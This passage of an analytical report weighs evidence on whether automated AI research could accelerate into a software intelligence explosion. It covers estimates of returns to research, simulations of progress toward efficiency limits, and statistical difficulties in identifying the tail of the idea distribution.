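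Other causes could affect AI companies as much as anyone else. Bloom and colleagues mention cuts to basic research and "defensive" research, which protects a company's market position without improving the technology. Clancy lists an ageing scientific workforce and the pressure to collect citations. Duplicated effort could be an even bigger problem among AI researchers who think alike.

Discoveries in other fields have the opposite effect. Bloom and colleagues note that an advance in materials science that improves chips would raise the measured productivity of chip research. The pool of chip ideas may therefore have been shrinking faster than a β of 0.2 implies, with outside discoveries offsetting part of the effect. A software intelligence explosion would benefit less from such discoveries because it would move much faster than the fields around it.

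Medicine provides the clearest sign that a shrinking pool of easy discoveries isn't the only influence on research productivity. The number of new drugs approved per effective researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then more than doubled by 2014. In cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling. A fixed pool with a constant β can't produce either rise, though a few good years for drug approvals could be luck.

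New technologies can also open new pools of easy discoveries. Guzey and colleagues argue that a decline within each existing technology says little about progress as a whole, since people invented cars instead of breeding ever faster horses. Bloom and colleagues included the whole economy partly to answer this objection, and medicine as a whole also covers successive technologies, from antibiotics to gene therapy. Research productivity fell in both, so new pools have evidently not opened fast enough to offset the decline, at least as these statistics measure it.

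### Applying the estimates to AI

Estimates of β from other fields differ too much to give a typical value that researchers could apply to AI. Nearly all are above zero, which means the growth rate produced by a research team of fixed size would fall. But whether automated research accelerates depends on whether β is below λm. If λ and m are both 1, β is well below that threshold for chips, probably above it for corn and close to it for listed companies.

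Chips are arguably the closest comparison to AI software. They have a clear technical target and many separate parts to improve, and their average β was low over more than 20 doublings. This is evidence that a technology can improve a millionfold without ideas becoming prohibitively scarce. However, β may have been rising towards the end, which an average wouldn't show, and the chip industry could draw on advances in physics, chemistry and optics that may have no equivalent for software. Direct estimates for AI software don't rely on a comparison, but they cover far fewer years.

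The much longer history of technology seems more favourable to acceleration. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short online post, argues that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them. If only difficulty mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, but growth has sped up over most of history. However, the population also grew enormously over that period, and a growing population can produce accelerating growth even when each person's research becomes less productive. This history therefore doesn't show that a fixed population of researchers could have produced accelerating growth.

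Automation would also increase research effort far more abruptly than in any of these records. Effort grew by about 4% a year in the economy and 7% in chips, which gave researchers time to divide up the work and open new lines of inquiry. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to be worse if research doubles within a year than if it grows gradually. The λ for a sudden thousandfold increase could therefore be well below the value implicit in their data, which would also lower r.

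## Evidence on research productivity in AI

Most estimates made directly from the history of AI software put r, the returns to research, at around 1, which is also the threshold for acceleration if research labour rises in proportion to A. Because the history is short, modest changes in what counts as progress or labour can move an estimate across the threshold.

### How to estimate r

Estimating r requires a measure of software efficiency, a count of researchers, and an idea production function that connects them. Studies usually measure efficiency by comparing how much computing power models from different years need to reach the same performance.

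Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI collects several such measurements in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. For recognising images in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, it halved every nine months. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 4.5 to 14.3 months for language and 4 to 25 months for images.

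Labour is harder to count. Some researchers use the number of papers or authors in a field, and others use the staff of AI companies. If efficiency and labour both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, or 1.23 doublings a year. Efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, or 1.43 times a year, so r would be about 1.2.

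Researchers can fit the whole equation if they have a full series of yearly data, but for most areas of AI they have only an average rate of progress over the period. They can determine r from that average, but not whether β has been rising.

### From chess to language models

Chess programs have better data than most AI software because their ratings record progress year by year. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used these ratings to estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which implies roughly a one in eight chance that r is above 1. On this evidence, progress from automated chess research with fixed hardware would probably slow down over time.

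Later estimates are higher. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought compared how quickly software efficiency had doubled in several domains with how quickly research inputs had grown, and estimated a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then derived a central estimate of 1.2 from computer vision. The same year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill fitted the idea production function to three subfields of AI, using publications to represent research labour. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, the range Chan and colleagues rely on.

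| Researchers | Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's third subfield, reinforcement learning, has the widest of their 90% intervals, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The two estimates for computer vision agree closely, but this is weak confirmation because they cover the same field over much the same period.

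Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research input, combining OpenAI's computing power, which grew about 3.7-fold a year, with its staff, which grew 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, so total input grew a little more than threefold a year. Efficiency roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues similarly get a value of 1 by assuming that efficiency and research input both triple each year.

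These last two figures apply when computing power and labour grow together. If computing power stays fixed and labour has only a third of the weight in research, even the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues base the tenfold speed-up described earlier on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before.

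To make progress ten times faster, A must double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5. Chan and colleagues let the first doubling take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. Nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, what is now a year's progress would take about five weeks.

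The 17-month figure depends heavily on λ, and 1.40 is an unusually high value for it. The data barely constrain λ, so one can lower it while keeping r at 1.39. All three rows in the next table fit a history of steady growth about equally well.

| λ | β | Doublings until progress is ten times faster | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 24 | 44 months |

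The starting pace matters just as much. At the older rate of one doubling every 8.4 months, the case in the first row would take 32 months instead of 17. But the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in speed that full automation would probably bring. If the first doubling took a month, all nine doublings would take less than four months. If r is below 1, which two of the three intervals allow, the tenfold acceleration never happens.

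### Efficiency and capability

All of these estimates use a single number for the state of AI software, which amounts to assuming that enough mediocre researchers can match a brilliant one. Tadepalli's model instead separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency here, unlike in ordinary usage. In the model, research requires all the tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

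Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of another 1,000. If AI learns to do every task without becoming more efficient, total research effort can't exceed the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. If AI instead becomes infinitely efficient but can do only 75% of the tasks, the limit is 35,000 however many chips the company buys, under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other. Efficiency raises the first limit and capability raises the second, so progress can keep accelerating only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough.

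In the model, efficiency grows as A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the two returns are

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency returns and the capability returns must both be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion, and the smaller of the two determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run. The efficiency returns are r, with η replacing the labour exponent m. The capability returns are larger when tasks substitute for each other more easily, because the remaining human tasks then hold research back less. At the central value of σ, 0.61, halving the human share raises the limit on research effort nearly sixfold.

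Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. In the estimate of efficiency growth, half the weight goes to a study of the cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions. That cost fell 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is split between the two training trends above and a much lower estimate, discussed below. Together, these give efficiency growth of 0.92 a year (in natural logarithms, where 0.69 is a doubling). Staff grew by 0.86 a year, so the efficiency returns are 1.07.

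Estimating the capability returns requires a measure of how much research AI can do, but nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The distribution of task lengths then determines how much more work a longer horizon automates. Among METR's tasks, the share of working hours in tasks longer than a given length falls roughly as a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.31. (This tail describes the length of tasks, not the quality of ideas.) Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Horizons doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to software. The resulting estimate of the capability returns is 3.45.

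Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Only efficiency falls short in another 37% of simulations, and only capability in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

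The growth rate of efficiency is the biggest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Efficiency growth is also where Tadepalli's choices matter most. Dropping the lowest of the four estimates and splitting its weight between the two training trends would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.24 and increase the share of simulations where they exceed 1 from 56% to nearly 70%. Counting the computing power used for experiments as a research input would instead lower the efficiency returns to 0.8.

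The capability estimate has a weaker basis but more room for error. It comes from 96 tasks, of which only 15 take people longer than four hours and none longer than 18.5. The best public models already have horizons beyond that. Fitting the tail from one hour upwards gives an exponent of 0.52 and capability returns of about 1.4. No one has measured σ for AI research, but even if tasks can't substitute for each other at all, the central estimate only falls to 1.35. METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the central estimate to about 4.2.

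The model never reaches full automation because some human tasks always remain. It also doesn't separately account for AI that is better than the best people at choosing what to work on, which Tadepalli acknowledges could matter a great deal.

### Progress that depends on more computing power

Most estimates credit researchers with any improvement that more computing power doesn't explain. If those improvements themselves relied on growing computing power, the estimates of r are too high to apply to a software intelligence explosion.

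Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025 by retraining older kinds of model with and without particular innovations and extrapolating the results to the largest training runs. Tadepalli reports that the changes they could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, leaving a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years from the rest. This is the low estimate in Tadepalli's average, and on its own it would put the efficiency returns at only 0.1.

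Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) describes a related problem, which is that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

Cunningham and colleagues show with an extreme example how misleading the usual method could be. Suppose better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training. If algorithms and computing power both improve tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold, and the usual method attributes a tenfold gain to researchers. If the supply of chips then stops growing, another tenfold improvement in algorithms adds nothing. An estimate of r from the first period would be no use for predicting the second.

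The size of the error is unclear, because growing computing power may itself have led companies to ideas that need large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers limited to the same chips would look for improvements that work on those chips, as academic laboratories already do. They would then be sampling a part of the pool that the leading companies have had little reason to explore, and that part could be richer or poorer than the record suggests.

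Data cause a similar problem. Some of the improvement credited to algorithms comes from better training data, which companies often pay for. If spending on data has grown faster than the research workforce, estimates that count only researchers are too high. However, AI systems can produce some kinds of data, and improvement from that data would count as part of the feedback loop.

### Counting researchers

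Counting a field's authors leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which owe much to earlier work in computer vision. The omission makes r too high if the number of missing researchers grew faster than the number counted, and too low if it grew more slowly.

The choice of denominator can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Staff at the leading companies more than doubled each year, but Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23% a year. Using that figure would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. The true value is presumably in between, since outsiders contribute ideas but most don't work on the leading models. Ho and Whitfill expect including academic research to lower the measured growth of both labour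 and computing power, and so raise r.

AI labour will push future estimates in the opposite direction. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate that counted only people would miss most of this growth in labour, making ideas appear to be getting easier to find.

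### What a doubling of efficiency is worth

Most estimates of r measure how efficiently models are trained, not how efficiently they run. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown how similar the returns are for the two. Both kinds of efficiency do seem to have improved at similar rates. Running costs fell 3.2-fold a year in Tadepalli's main source, and training costs for language models fell about 2.7-fold a year.

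It is less clear how much extra labour a more capable model provides. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. They also estimate how many extra copies of a model each point is worth. Together, these estimates imply that doubling efficiency is worth as much as having two to four times as many copies, so the labour exponent m would be between 1 and 2.

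Their estimate of what a point is worth comes from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Tadepalli cites the same study for a different trade-off, in which using 10 to 100 times as much compute to train a model cuts the compute needed to run it by a factor of 10 at the same level of performance. If better algorithms have the same effect as more training, m is between 0.5 and 1.

The threshold for r is 1/m, which ranges from 0.5 to 2 across these figures. Every central estimate of r in the first table falls within that range. Determining whether automated research accelerates therefore requires measuring m as well as r.

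### Gains after pretraining

Most estimates cover only pretraining. They leave out improvements to later training and to the software around the model, which produced much of the recent progress in AI, including models that reason at length before answering. The estimates therefore understate both the rate of progress and r.

Estimates that try to include everything vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list one of 3.5-fold a year and another, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), of tenfold. Dividing each by the growth of company staff shows how much r depends on the choice:

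| Measure of software progress | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running costs of open models | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| All software, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| Training efficiency, as in the 17-month calculation | 6.3-fold | 2.1 |
| All software, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

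The higher values aren't necessarily better. Further training also uses computing power and purchased data, both of which have grown quickly, so a broader measure of progress that includes this training needs to count those inputs too.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on the existing data would add little, and propose experiments instead. One would vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much software progress comes from improvements in data. If most of it does, they would consider an explosion less likely.

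In another set of experiments, researchers would receive randomly assigned computing budgets, and the experimenters would compare how much each group improved the software. Random assignment avoids the problem that labour and computing power have always grown together. A third set would take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in large ones, to find out how far small tests can replace large ones.

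These experiments are expensive, and testing methods at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing the human teams with AI agents. Alternatively, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, though the managers may not know.

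Cunningham and colleagues describe a small experiment METR ran on speeding up nanoGPT training. An AI agent found cheap improvements at first, but gained almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, based on interviews with contributors, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run.

These experiments, like the test Trammell suggests, mostly concern λ and the bottlenecks. Measuring β requires following the same kind of research while A rises a long way. Repeating an experiment with each new generation of software would come closer to measuring β, as long as the teams and budgets stayed comparable.

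### Counting ideas in the AI literature

Another approach counts ideas instead of measuring efficiency. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed the titles and abstracts of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They treat each noun as an idea. To be counted, a noun must pass a test: at least ten papers must use it in each of two consecutive years. It is new the first time it passes. The stock of active ideas includes every noun that has ever passed, but a noun is removed after three years of failing the test and can return later.

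The share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and again after the transformer in 2017, but declined after each rise. Lu and colleagues model the stock of active ideas with a curve from ecology, in which a population grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off at the most its environment can support. They fit separate curves to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017, and let the stock decay once it is near its ceiling.

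Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the stock then fell slightly below it after AlexNet and far below it after the transformer. Since large language models arrived, the stock has begun to bend downwards before reaching the new ceiling, though Lu and colleagues say there are too few years of data to be sure. They found similar cycles in structural biology, after an advance in electron microscopy and again after AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

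One view is that a successful method draws researchers away from everything else, leaving fewer ideas to combine into the next breakthrough. On this view, researchers aren't using up a fixed pool of discoveries. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. Authors moved between the field's three main branches (AI, systems and theory) 919,000 times, and 54% of those moves were into AI. The distribution of keywords barely changed from 1990 to 2017, then became more unequal.

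There is strong evidence that researchers' attention has narrowed, but much weaker evidence that ideas are running out. Counting new nouns in abstracts doesn't measure improvements in A. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words long before 2017, so the transformer, the most important idea of the period, may not have added any new nouns. A method can also disappear from abstracts because everyone uses it and no one mentions it any more.

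A more basic problem is that each growth curve has six adjustable parameters, but the cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly observations, so a close fit there means very little. The counts for the last years are also doubtful, because a noun can't pass the test in 2025 without data from 2026, and any 2025 papers that the database hadn't yet indexed would lower the count for 2024.

Several of the findings look more like a change of paradigm than a shrinking pool of discoveries. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, which couldn't happen if everyone were drawing from one fixed set of ideas. In structural biology, AlphaFold revived research topics that had been nearly abandoned, so those topics had not been exhausted. Language models also kept becoming more efficient after 2017, and the most recent estimates of that growth are among the highest.

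Lu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that converging on the best method can be efficient for a field, but say that what matters is how much variety remains for finding the next method. Only the next breakthrough, or a long wait for it, could test that claim. Three cycles in AI and two in biology are too few to show that narrower attention delays discovery.

If they are right, the effect is more a case of duplication than of ideas getting harder to find, because researchers who all work on variations of one design make few independent attempts at a discovery. Copies of one AI model may be even more alike than human researchers, but a company can assign some of them to neglected approaches, and the copies have no careers to risk.

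## Upper limits, and whether past trends can show how close they are

Software on a fixed set of chips can't improve forever, because the chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of those must be the best. People disagree about how much software will improve before r falls below 1.

Progress may stop well before the ultimate limit, and Ord lists several ways this could happen. Even the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible program, the training data might contain too little about some subjects, or progress might stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

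### How far away the limit might be

Estimates of the upper limit usually start from the human brain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts a person's lifetime of learning at about 10^24 calculations, and projects that GPT-6 would need about 10^29 to train. If each calculation is equally useful in both, software could become about 100,000 times more efficient just by matching the brain's efficiency.

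In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden list ways in which learning could become more efficient than a person's:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
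| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

The largest estimated gain comes from applying a language-model rule of about 20 pieces of training data per parameter to the brain. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, so by this rule it is badly undertrained. The rule may not hold for brains.

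Multiplied together, the gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. They then add 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for the gap between the brain and the first AI that can do all AI research, for a total of 6 to 16. The other Forethought estimate is about 12, but it is based on the same list, so it doesn't independently confirm their range. Past gains offer little support for such large numbers. The biggest that Davidson and Houlden mention is a hundredfold fall, over three years, in the computing power needed to match GPT-2.

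### Simulating the approach to the limit

Davidson and Houlden use this range in a simulation of fully automated research with a fixed supply of chips. Its results depend mainly on three parameters:

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r after the jump | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude to the limit | 6 | 11 | 16 |

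A fourth, less important parameter represents the diminishing returns to adding researchers.

The initial jump is the speed-up Davidson and Houlden expect if every human researcher is replaced by 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model suggested speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

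Their value of r starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it because better training also makes models more capable, then raise it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining. They lower it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for easy discoveries at ever larger scales. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for the progress that will happen before full automation. The increases and the reductions each total about threefold, so the result is close to the starting estimate, but an error in any adjustment could move r across the threshold.

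From then on, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. Progress therefore accelerates for the first 1 − 1/r of the distance to the limit, where r is the starting value. At the median values, that is one-sixth of 11 orders of magnitude, or roughly a 70-fold improvement. By their equations, the pace would peak at less than a third above its level just after the initial jump.

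Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. They measured the results in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting progress from both software and hardware. Three years of progress is equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in computing power. The last column of the next table, calculated for this report as a check, shows the probability if the pace stayed constant after the initial jump.

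| Progress | Achieved within | Probability in the simulation | With a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, acceleration in some runs and slowdown in others nearly cancel out, so the one-year probabilities mostly reflect the guess about the initial jump. The feedback loop matters more for the four-month figures. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress could easily be more than three times as fast for a year and might be more than ten times as fast, but that 30 times as fast would take a major paradigm shift. They have little confidence in the exact numbers.

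### How returns fall on the way

The steady decline of r is a convenient assumption. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who has made a similar estimate, thinks there is a good chance that returns fall much more sharply near the limit. In that case, r would fall less before then, so progress could accelerate for longer before a more sudden stop.

Greenblatt bases his view partly on computer chips, whose returns to research have stayed high through many doublings. Davidson replied that chips are a difficult case because nobody knows how close they are to their limit. If that limit is the minimum energy conventional computing needs to erase a bit of information, Forethought's figures imply that chips could still become about three million times more efficient.

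How r declines matters as much as how far away the limit is. Suppose r starts at 1.39, the ratio of Chan and colleagues' average λ to their average β, and the limit is 12 orders of magnitude away. If r declines steadily, acceleration ends after a roughly 2,000-fold improvement. In a Pareto pool with a hard ceiling, acceleration continues until software is within a factor of six of the limit, after improving by more than 11 orders of magnitude.

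Davidson and Houlden say their assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until the last factor of ten, or collapse early because further gains need enormous experiments. Josephson found that the most valuable improvements at large scale take the most computing power to discover, which is a reason to take an early collapse seriously.

### Why the tail is hard to identify

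Measuring the decline from data would be better than assuming it. The usual method is to plot the chance of exceeding each level of quality on logarithmic axes. A Pareto distribution gives a straight line, and a lognormal gives a curve that bends downwards. A Pareto distribution with a ceiling gives a line that stays almost straight until it nears the ceiling, then drops steeply. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) recommends looking for a downward bend as a sign of a tail thinner than a power law's, but warns that a lognormal can look like a power law over a limited range.

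*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) illustrates this with samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all of which look roughly straight. The same paper tests 24 real data sets, from earthquakes to book sales. Seventeen are consistent with a power law, but for most of these a lognormal is also plausible. One of these is the citation counts of 415,000 scientific papers, so even a very large sample may not show which distribution is right. The choice of distribution matters little within the range of the data, but predictions about rare, extreme values can differ enormously.

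Looking only at the largest values makes the problem worse. Statisticians had used the ten largest steel plants in the United States and Canada to illustrate a power law. In *Strong, Weak and False Inverse Power Laws*, Perline (2005) added figures for the other 75 plants. The power law no longer fit, while a lognormal fit all but the smallest plant reasonably well. Published AI research is a similar sample, because people rarely report ideas that failed.

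Estimates of r for AI software use even less information, because they infer the tail from the path of the frontier, without a list of ideas or a count of draws. For most areas of AI, they also use a single average rate of progress, which can't show whether β is rising. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the evidence for a constant rate weak and suggest that models that reason before answering may have sped up progress.

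Even the average value of r is uncertain. Erdil and colleagues give a 90% interval of 1.28 to 6.90 for SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Their interval for linear programming is 0.25 to 3.10. Data this imprecise would not show a gradual fall in r.

### Two pools with the same r today

An example calculated for this reference follows the Pareto and lognormal pools compared earlier from one doubling to the next. It starts from λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the values behind Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up. It assumes that research labour is proportional to A and ignores luck. One pool has a Pareto tail with α = 1.01, and the other is lognormal with σ = 3, starting where its β is also 1.01. The table shows the pace of progress relative to the start.

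| Doublings of A | Pace, Pareto | Pace, lognormal | β, lognormal | r, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.27 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 1.55 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 26 | 0.9 | 1.83 | 0.76 |

Progress keeps accelerating in the Pareto pool, where β stays at 1.01. In the lognormal pool, the pace of progress peaks at 2.25 times its starting level after A has doubled 5.9 times, a 60-fold increase. After 12 doublings, progress is slower than at the start.

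The difference is hard to see while it is still small. Suppose A starts out growing at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. After six months, A is less than 3% higher in the Pareto pool. After a year, A has doubled 4.7 times in the Pareto pool and 4.0 times in the lognormal one. After 16 months, the lognormal pool is at its peak, while the Pareto pool has produced 12 doublings and is two-thirds of a month from infinity. (Delays between rounds of improvement would prevent that.)

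*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the word "explosion" only for acceleration that continues as A grows without limit, not for acceleration at the present level of A. Both pools accelerate at the start, but only the Pareto pool meets this definition, and no bounded pool could. The 49% of simulations that end in an explosion therefore assume that today's exponents hold forever.

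The lognormal pool with σ = 3 is an illustration, not a forecast. In this pool, a β of 1.01 implies that researchers have made only about 110 draws. The pool also fits the past poorly. The efficiency of language models doubled nearly 16 times between 2012 and 2023, which would put the best method of 2012 below the median idea in the pool. Either the pool is much wider or new paradigms have refilled it. A wider pool is even harder to tell apart from a Pareto one. In the widest pool compared earlier (σ = 6.3), β rises by only about 0.02 per doubling.

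### What would tell the tails apart

The most direct sign would be a change in β over successive doublings. In the example, r falls by 0.16 over the first two doublings. The estimate for chess programs, where the data are unusually good, has a standard error of 0.15. Even with estimates that precise at both points, the difference would have a standard error of 0.21, which is larger than the fall. After six doublings, the fall would be 0.39, or nearly two standard errors, but by then the acceleration would be over. An earlier warning would require much better data, such as repeated experiments with fixed teams and budgets.

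A thinning tail should also make individual improvements smaller. In the Pareto pool, half of all new records at least double the previous one, no matter how high A has risen. In the lognormal pool, that share falls from 52% at the start to 39% after six doublings and 29% after twelve. But each pool produces only four or five records on the way to the lognormal peak, far too few to show this decline.

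Real AI software improves in many small steps. If its efficiency is the product of many parts that can be improved separately, each part has its own series of records, and together they could provide hundreds of observations. Researchers would have to report small gains as carefully as large ones. If they reported only improvements above 1%, for example, gains that shrank below that would be missing from the data and wouldn't lower the average.

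A sudden jump in research effort could let researchers estimate λ and β separately, which steady growth doesn't allow. If effort jumps while A barely changes, the immediate change in the pace of progress depends only on λ. If effort then stays at its new level, researchers can estimate β from how quickly progress slows. Faster progress also lets them observe more doublings in a given time.

If research effort jumps a hundredfold and then stays constant, the initial speed-up is the same in both of the example's pools. After six doublings, the pace in the Pareto pool has fallen to 1/67 of its level just after the jump, and the pace in the lognormal pool to 1/150. The gap between the pools is no larger than before, but λ no longer obscures it.

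Deploying AI researchers could create such a jump, but it would be a clean test only if computing power for experiments grew in step with labour. Otherwise a shortage of chips could slow progress in the same way as a thinning tail. No such result could rule out a hard ceiling further up, because a Pareto pool that ends 12 orders of magnitude above today's frontier has nearly the same β as an endless one for the first 30 of its 40 doublings.
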